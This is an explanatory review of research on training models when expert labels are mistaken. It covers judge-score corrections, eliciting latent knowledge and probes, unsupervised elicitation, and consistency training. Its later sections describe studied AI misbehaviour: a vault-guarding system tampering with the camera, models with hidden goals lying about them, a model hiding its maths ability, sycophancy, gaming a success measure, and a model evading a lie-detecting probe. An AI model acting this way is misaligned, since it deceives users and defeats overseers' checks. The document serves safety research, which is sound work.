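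Few real panels are that bad. When the three annotators were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, Dawid and Skene's method did best on four of the five sets after 200 training steps. By 2,000 steps, Ghiasvand and colleagues' method, which learns the annotators' expertise, did best on four. They explain that the models trained on Dawid and Skene's labels had started to memorise the remaining errors in those labels, while their own method keeps revising its estimates.

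They also used labels from real crowdworkers. On Wikipedia comments that workers had marked as personal attacks or not, the 250-million-parameter model reached 93.5% with learned expertise, 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% with majority voting. On two other sets, learned expertise beat the best alternative by between 0.7 and 2.3 points. The researchers had built these training pools from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which exaggerates the differences between workers that the method uses. On a fourth set, whose raters were about equally good, learning expertise made no difference.

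None of this tests what happens when annotators share a blind spot. In the version with "systematic" errors, each simulated annotator made a different fixed mistake, so the mistakes did not reinforce one another. The method also gives each annotator a single number for expertise, so it cannot represent a doctor who is excellent except on subtle lesions.

### Learning from the cases where two instruments agree

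Gutierrez and Papa faced a related problem in intensive care. Patients on a ventilator often cannot say whether they are short of breath, so an observer scores their behaviour. A newer measure calculates the effort of breathing from the ventilator's pressure and flow signals, but when it disagrees with the observer's score, either could be wrong.

Their method relies on cases where the two agree. If each is wrong 15% of the time, independently, then among these cases the share of wrong labels is

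0.15² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 3%

Gutierrez and Papa train five different kinds of classifier on the cases where two sets of labels agree, using other measurements, and use the classifiers' votes to label the rest. They tested this on 569 breast tumours with known diagnoses, using two sets of labels to which they had added random errors. With 15% of the labels wrong in each set, the method raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.97. With 30% wrong in one and 20% in the other, accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.94.

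The planted errors were independent, as the method requires. Gutierrez and Papa point out that in practice deep sedation could reduce both a patient's breathing effort and the visible signs of distress, so both instruments would miss the same patients. Suppose both instruments are wrong together on 10% of patients, and each also errs independently on the rest, bringing its total error rate to 15%. Then about 11% of the labels they agree on are wrong, instead of 3%. The five classifiers can also learn these shared errors, because they follow a pattern.

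The two instruments agreed on 227 of 281 pairs of measurements from 45 real patients. Adjudication raised the reported accuracy of the effort measure from 81% to 86%, because 14 of its 27 apparent false alarms became true negatives. There was no independent truth to check this against. The classifiers had also classified the effort measure as wrong in those 14 cases, so the improvement comes from their correction and not from the measure itself. Gutierrez and Papa recommend using the method alongside the unadjusted analysis to check how sensitive a result is to errors in the reference.

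### Correcting the training loss

A small sample of trusted labels can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. If specialists adjudicate a few hundred photographs, the developer can estimate the ordinary graders' false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b by comparing their grades with the specialists' grades.

Developers can use these rates for loss correction. The model estimates the probability of disease, p, and the developer uses the earlier formula, a + (1 − a − b)p, to convert it into the probability of a "diseased" grade before comparing it with the actual grade. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.25, a photograph that is 90% likely to show disease should be graded "diseased" only 67.6% of the time. A "healthy" grade therefore changes the model less than it would without the correction. After training, the developer uses p itself. The corrections for noisy rewards in reinforcement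 learning use the same algebra.

Ghiasvand and colleagues object that such methods usually need clean labels or strong assumptions about the errors. Guan and colleagues' experiment suggests what can go wrong without clean labels. They estimated the error rates by treating the doctors' average opinion as the truth, and correcting for those rates raised the share of wrong grades by 0.9 percentage points. They suspected the correction was sensitive to differences between datasets in how common each grade was. Their estimates also could not include any mistake the doctors shared.

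If the developer uses trusted labels only to estimate average error rates, the model can still be wrong on cases that graders often miss. In an earlier example, graders missed 70% of subtle lesions, so a model trained on their labels gave photographs of them an output of 0.3. Correcting with the average rates above turns 0.3 into (0.3 − 0.01)/0.74, or 0.39, and the model still classifies the eye as healthy. The developer would need enough trusted labels for subtle lesions to estimate a separate error rate for them.

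### Correcting a score

The same idea can correct a test score when a language model marks the answers. Suppose such a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If a share θ of a model's answers is right, the judge passes 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) of them. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

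An observed pass rate of 70% becomes (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.70, or 71.4%. The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. This judge would pass 41% of answers from a model that is right 30% of the time, and 83% from one that is right 90% of the time. It therefore overstates the accuracy of weak models, understates that of strong ones and makes the gap between them look smaller.

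Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, s and c are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the trusted sample. A large n shrinks only the first term, so having the judge mark a million answers does not remove the uncertainty from a small trusted sample. Because the other two terms usually differ in size, Lee and colleagues advise starting with about ten trusted labels each for right and wrong answers, then collecting more of whichever kind narrows the interval faster.

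In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average human score minus the judge's average score on a small random sample. If the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers, and on 200 of the same kind it passes 142 while people pass 146, the judge is 2 points too harsh and the estimate is 72%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain a refinement that gives the judge less weight when its marks correlate poorly with people's. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

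These are the approximate 95% margins for the judge in the example, when the true rate is 71.4%:

| Evidence | Margin |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | ±6.3 points |
| 200 human labels, 1,000 judged answers, Rogan–Gladen | ±7.9 points |
| 200 human labels, unlimited judged answers, Rogan–Gladen | ±6.8 points |
| 200 human labels, unlimited judged answers, prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |

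The two Rogan–Gladen rows assume that the trusted sample contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers. In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen formula, but this would change if the judge were more accurate.

The Rogan–Gladen formula does have an advantage when the trusted sample comes from a different model. Suppose the 200 labels are for an older model that was right half the time. The judge passed 55% of that model's answers, so it looked 5 points too lenient, and prediction-powered inference would lower the new model's score from 70% to 65%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 71.4%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it when the two sets of answers differ, but it works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

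### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that the number of trusted labels a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between its marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited judged answers, n trusted labels give an estimate at most as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels would give without the judge. In the example ρ² is 0.48, so 200 trusted labels with the judge can match at most about 380 without it.

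They then show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, this factor cannot exceed 2. Suppose the model and the judge each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, independently. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, which happens on 18% of questions, and the judge is wrong in half of these cases. Adding the judge's marks then makes 100 human labels worth about 164. The gain is smaller if the model and the judge tend to make the same mistakes.

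In tests on two common benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using models as judges cut the cost of human labels by more than half only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. Developers most want help with new models that may surpass every available judge. For those models, a judge can at best halve the cost, though this may still be worthwhile when the labels come from specialists.

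Trusted labels are still needed even when a judge has high agreement with experts. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. Dorner and colleagues also prove that using a classifier as the answer key for strictly better classifiers reverses their true order, because every further improvement adds a disagreement with the key.

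### Comparing models and setting thresholds

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies these corrections to developers' pass-or-fail decisions by adjusting the pass mark instead of the score. Suppose a model may fail on at most 5% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 10% of acceptable answers. The judge would flag 14% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95), so the developer compares the observed rate with 14%, allowing for chance.

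*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one because the judge's error rates may differ between them, especially if one model has learned to write persuasive wrong answers. Suppose that model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers but rejects only 60% of its wrong ones, instead of 80%. The judge would then pass 70% of its answers (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and a developer who still assumed the 80% rejection rate would estimate the model's accuracy at 71.4%. The developer needs fresh human labels for each model's answers to avoid this error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends the correction to judges that are more reliable on some kinds of answer than on others, by dividing the answers into groups.

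None of these corrections removes from the score a mistake shared by the people who supply the trusted labels. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human verdicts as correct and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

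## Separating what a model knows from what its experts believe

When all the available experts share a mistake, comparing their labels cannot reveal it, because the labels look exactly as they would if the experts were right. Take a faint pattern in the retina that every ophthalmologist ignores. Two explanations fit the doctors' grades equally well:

| Explanation | Eyes with the pattern | What the doctors do | Grades |
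|---|---|---|---|
| The truth plus a bias | Diseased | Overlook the disease | All "healthy" |
| A different truth and no bias | Healthy | Grade correctly | All "healthy" |

Both explanations predict every grade the doctors have given or will give. New evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other, so a developer who is 90% sure that the doctors are right will still be 90% sure after a million more grades. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about inferring what people want, makes this point about any two theories with identical predictions, and notes that either theory will do for making predictions. A developer can therefore forecast the doctors' grades without knowing which explanation is true, but needs to know which is true to tell patients whether they are ill.

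To choose between the explanations, a developer needs something besides labels. Later outcomes would help if someone recorded them. Otherwise, the developer has to assume something about how experts go wrong, or use information the model learned from other sources.

### Inferring goals and mistakes together

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because people also make systematic mistakes. An observer then has to infer both the person's goals and the planner p, which is the procedure, sound or flawed, that turns goals into behaviour. The goals are written as a reward function R that gives a value to each action in each situation.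 The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the goals and always produces the observed behaviour. So even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any goals. Using an earlier result, they add that whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some goals that fit the person's behaviour would make the system's loss at least half the largest possible.

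Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the goals and the planner. Consider a doctor who sends home a patient with mild chest pain, who turns out to be having a heart attack:

| Doctor's goals | Planner | Program |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what the doctor does | Always picks the best action | Short |
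| To avoid what the doctor does | Always picks the worst action | Short |
| None | Follows the doctor's habits, whatever the goals | Short |
| To help patients | Mostly sound, but underestimates the risk when pain is mild | Long |
| To harm patients | The same, but works against its own goals | About as long |

Every program has to contain the doctor's behaviour, because running the planner on the goals reproduces it. The three absurd explanations at the top add only a few lines to that. The realistic one also has to specify each bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also cannot distinguish the helpful doctor from the malicious one, because their programs differ by little more than two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann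 prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic one is longer and give informal arguments for this.

In reply to their own result, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. They hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to infer people's goals and mistakes. In the example, assuming that doctors want their patients to survive eliminates every row but the realistic one. Their hope is plausible, but nobody has shown which assumptions are enough in general, and a wrong one can lead to a confident wrong answer. Asking people about their goals doesn't fully solve the problem either, since what they say about their own values can change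 with the order of the questions.

### The diamond and the camera

A model may have learned more about the world than its training labels contain. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how developers could get at this extra information in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They say a model "knows" something if the information is present in its internal calculations and affects its predictions, even if its answers never mention it.

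In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system considers many such series and carries out the one whose forecast people would rate best. But some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would still look perfect. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering.

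Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a further part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about the scene. The developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly about complicated ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would say. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, they answer:

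| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the failed robbery and the visible theft correctly, and both reporters' answers match those labels. Training then produces whichever reporter is easier for the network to learn.

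Predictable mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator, because training rewards agreement with the labels. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 training scenes contain a convincing fake, and the people label them "yes". The translator contradicts those 50 labels, while the simulator matches all 10,000. With ten times as many labels, the translator would contradict about 500. Random slips would not have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them.

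### Two penalties and their counterexamples

An extra penalty during training might separate the two reporters if the labels cannot. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*.

One of the winning proposals penalised the reporter for answers that change a lot when the predictor's internal values change a little. Suppose a robber raises a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The events in the vault barely differ between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives the same answer both times. The human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe", so the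 penalty would count against it.

However, the predictor might store its information as something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then change very few internal values but reverse the meaning. A truthful reporter would have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty could be larger for the translator than for the simulator.

Other proposals penalised the reporter for reading too many of the predictor's internal values. The simulator needs information about what the video shows, while the translator may need only the values that record where the diamond is. But predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than establishing the truth. If the camera clearly shows a diamond on the pedestal, a few values may be enough to predict that a person will say "yes", even though whether the diamond is real may depend on a long chain of events. Making the reporter read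 the same few values every time would not work either, because the predictor may not always store a given fact in the same place.

These counterexamples describe networks that could exist. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe one plausible way it could fail. A penalty with a known counterexample might still work on most real networks.

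### Probes on models trained to err

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. They fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The labels were correct when a question mentioned "Alice" and followed a wrong rule when it mentioned "Bob". For example, under Bob's rule a sum is right only if its first digit is one too high.

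They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal values at one layer, to predict Alice's answers. A probe can succeed on her questions by detecting either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. Bob's questions show which of the two it detects, much as the faked picture distinguishes the two reporters.

In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe identified the right answers with an average AUC of 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. The probes worked best in the middle layers.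 In later layers, some of them matched the model's wrong output instead.

This is good evidence that a network can still represent the right answer after learning to give a wrong one. But the probes were trained only on correct labels. If experts misjudge even the easy cases, a probe trained on their labels can learn their mistake. The method therefore needs some cases that the experts certainly get right.

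A probe can beat a model's stated answers without revealing hidden knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributes much of the advantage to better calibration, meaning that the probe is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After fine-tuning on correct answers, one of the models did better overall than a probe on the original model.

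Researchers have more recently tested whether probes can detect lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) covers eight models with hidden goals, which lied about those goals when asked. The researchers removed each model's written reasoning and asked whether it had answered truthfully. A probe on the model's activations separated lies from honest denials with a median AUC of 0.91, but the model's own reply to the question did equally well. With the false-positive rate set at 2%, the probe caught about 40% of the lies. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, it would catch about 40 and wrongly flag 198 honest answers. On a model that hid its mathematical ability, every linear or similar probe tested had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.64.

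### Training on a model's own consistent answers

Developers could also avoid the experts' mistakes by not using their labels at all. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. They give the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and train a probe that assigns a probability of truth to each version. With p₁ for the "Yes" version and p₂ for the "No" version, the probe minimises

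loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The loss is zero when the probe assigns a probability of 1 to one version and 0 to the other. The hope was that few features of a model's internal values other than truth would behave this consistently.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the question can reach a loss of zero. For example, a probe that outputs "yes" for every question with an even number of words is perfectly consistent, and so is a probe that always predicts what an expert would say.

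Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that such probes find whatever feature stands out most. They introduced a character called Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, then added her opinion, chosen at random, to film reviews. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. They expect future methods to have the same difficulty in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

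Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success with a stronger kind of consistency. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a set of labels the score

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers both marked correct. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

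| Task | Outside labels used for comparison | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | One person's choice | 65.5% | 68.0% |

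The blog posts give the clearest evidence that this method can surpass human judges, because the bloggers' gender was on record and five annotators identified it correctly only about 60% of the time. The annotators were not specialists, though. The result for helpful replies is weaker evidence, because the answer key was a majority vote of four people and includes any mistakes they shared.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as a chatbot trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't show that the chatbot's answers were more often true.

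*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the method gets its information from pretraining, because searching for coherent answers favours those that pretraining made likely. That explains why the method failed when Wen and colleagues tested it by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Pretraining had not led the model to connect the sun with quality, so it did no better than guessing.

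It also means that a mistake in the pretraining text can survive. If every textbook wrongly treats the faint pattern in the retina as harmless, then labelling all such eyes "healthy" is coherent but wrong.

Most tests of these methods also use unusually convenient data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried a range of methods on harder data, though they replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a related method that needs less compute. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Other tests had almost no examples of the harmful kind the method was meant to detect, or mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no right answer. No method performed reliably well, and adding correct labels for easier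 questions only partly helped.

### When consistency entrenches a fault

Training a model to agree with itself can make an existing fault worse. Suppose a model endorses a user's wrong answer 70% of the time, and a developer trains it on the majority verdict of three attempts. The majority will endorse the wrong answer 78% of the time. If the model had started at 30%, the majority would endorse it only 22% of the time.

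Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. In one method, for example, the model revises its own draft. In another, it trains only on answers that stay the same across different formats. The effect depended on the fault:

| Planted fault | Share of runs in which it became less common |
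|---|---|
| Broadly harmful behaviour after narrow bad training | 72% |
| Gaming the measure of success | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading cue | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% |

To make models agree too readily, Africa and Mani trained them on conversations in which users correctly gave the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). They suggest that consistency training strengthened this habit because the behavior is so uniform, with the model validating and praising whatever the user proposes. Attempts to game a measure vary much more from case to case. A mistake that experts share and repeat in print is probably more like the habit of agreement.

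Consistency training raised the rate of wrong agreement by about 20 percentage points on average in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the fault was planted, but it made almost no difference in versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with consistency training, starting from models that usually answered honestly when the user offered no opinion. Training the models on one unselected answer of their own to each question did not increase wrong agreement, which suggests that the increase came from choosing or revising answers for consistency.

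### How far the test models resemble real systems

Like a system trained on mistaken experts, the models with planted errors can contain the information for a right answer and still give a wrong one. But in Mallen and colleagues' experiment, the networks also needed the right answer for Alice's questions, so training preserved it. Training a retinal network only on grades does not reward it for representing a disease that every grader overlooks. The predictor in the vault is trained to forecast what the camera will show, which does reward representing tampering. Probes are therefore more promising for a system that also predicts outcomes than for one that predicts only experts' opinions.

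Planted faults may also be easier to undo. Bob's errors depend on a single name in the prompt, whereas an expert's blind spot depends on what the case looks like. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites work in which simple prompts removed most planted behaviours, and other work in which training on harmless, unrelated data erased them. It also describes a proposal to test methods on censored language models instead, because they withhold real knowledge.

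Tests of lie detection also simplify the problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates detectors on 13 trained models that describe their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and then deny it when asked. A model that has learned its experts' mistake as fact is not hiding anything when it repeats that mistake. Nor had any of the 13 been trained against the detectors. If developers rewarded a model for satisfying a probe, the probe would become another proxy, and the model might learn to change the internal values that the probe reads without becoming more truthful.
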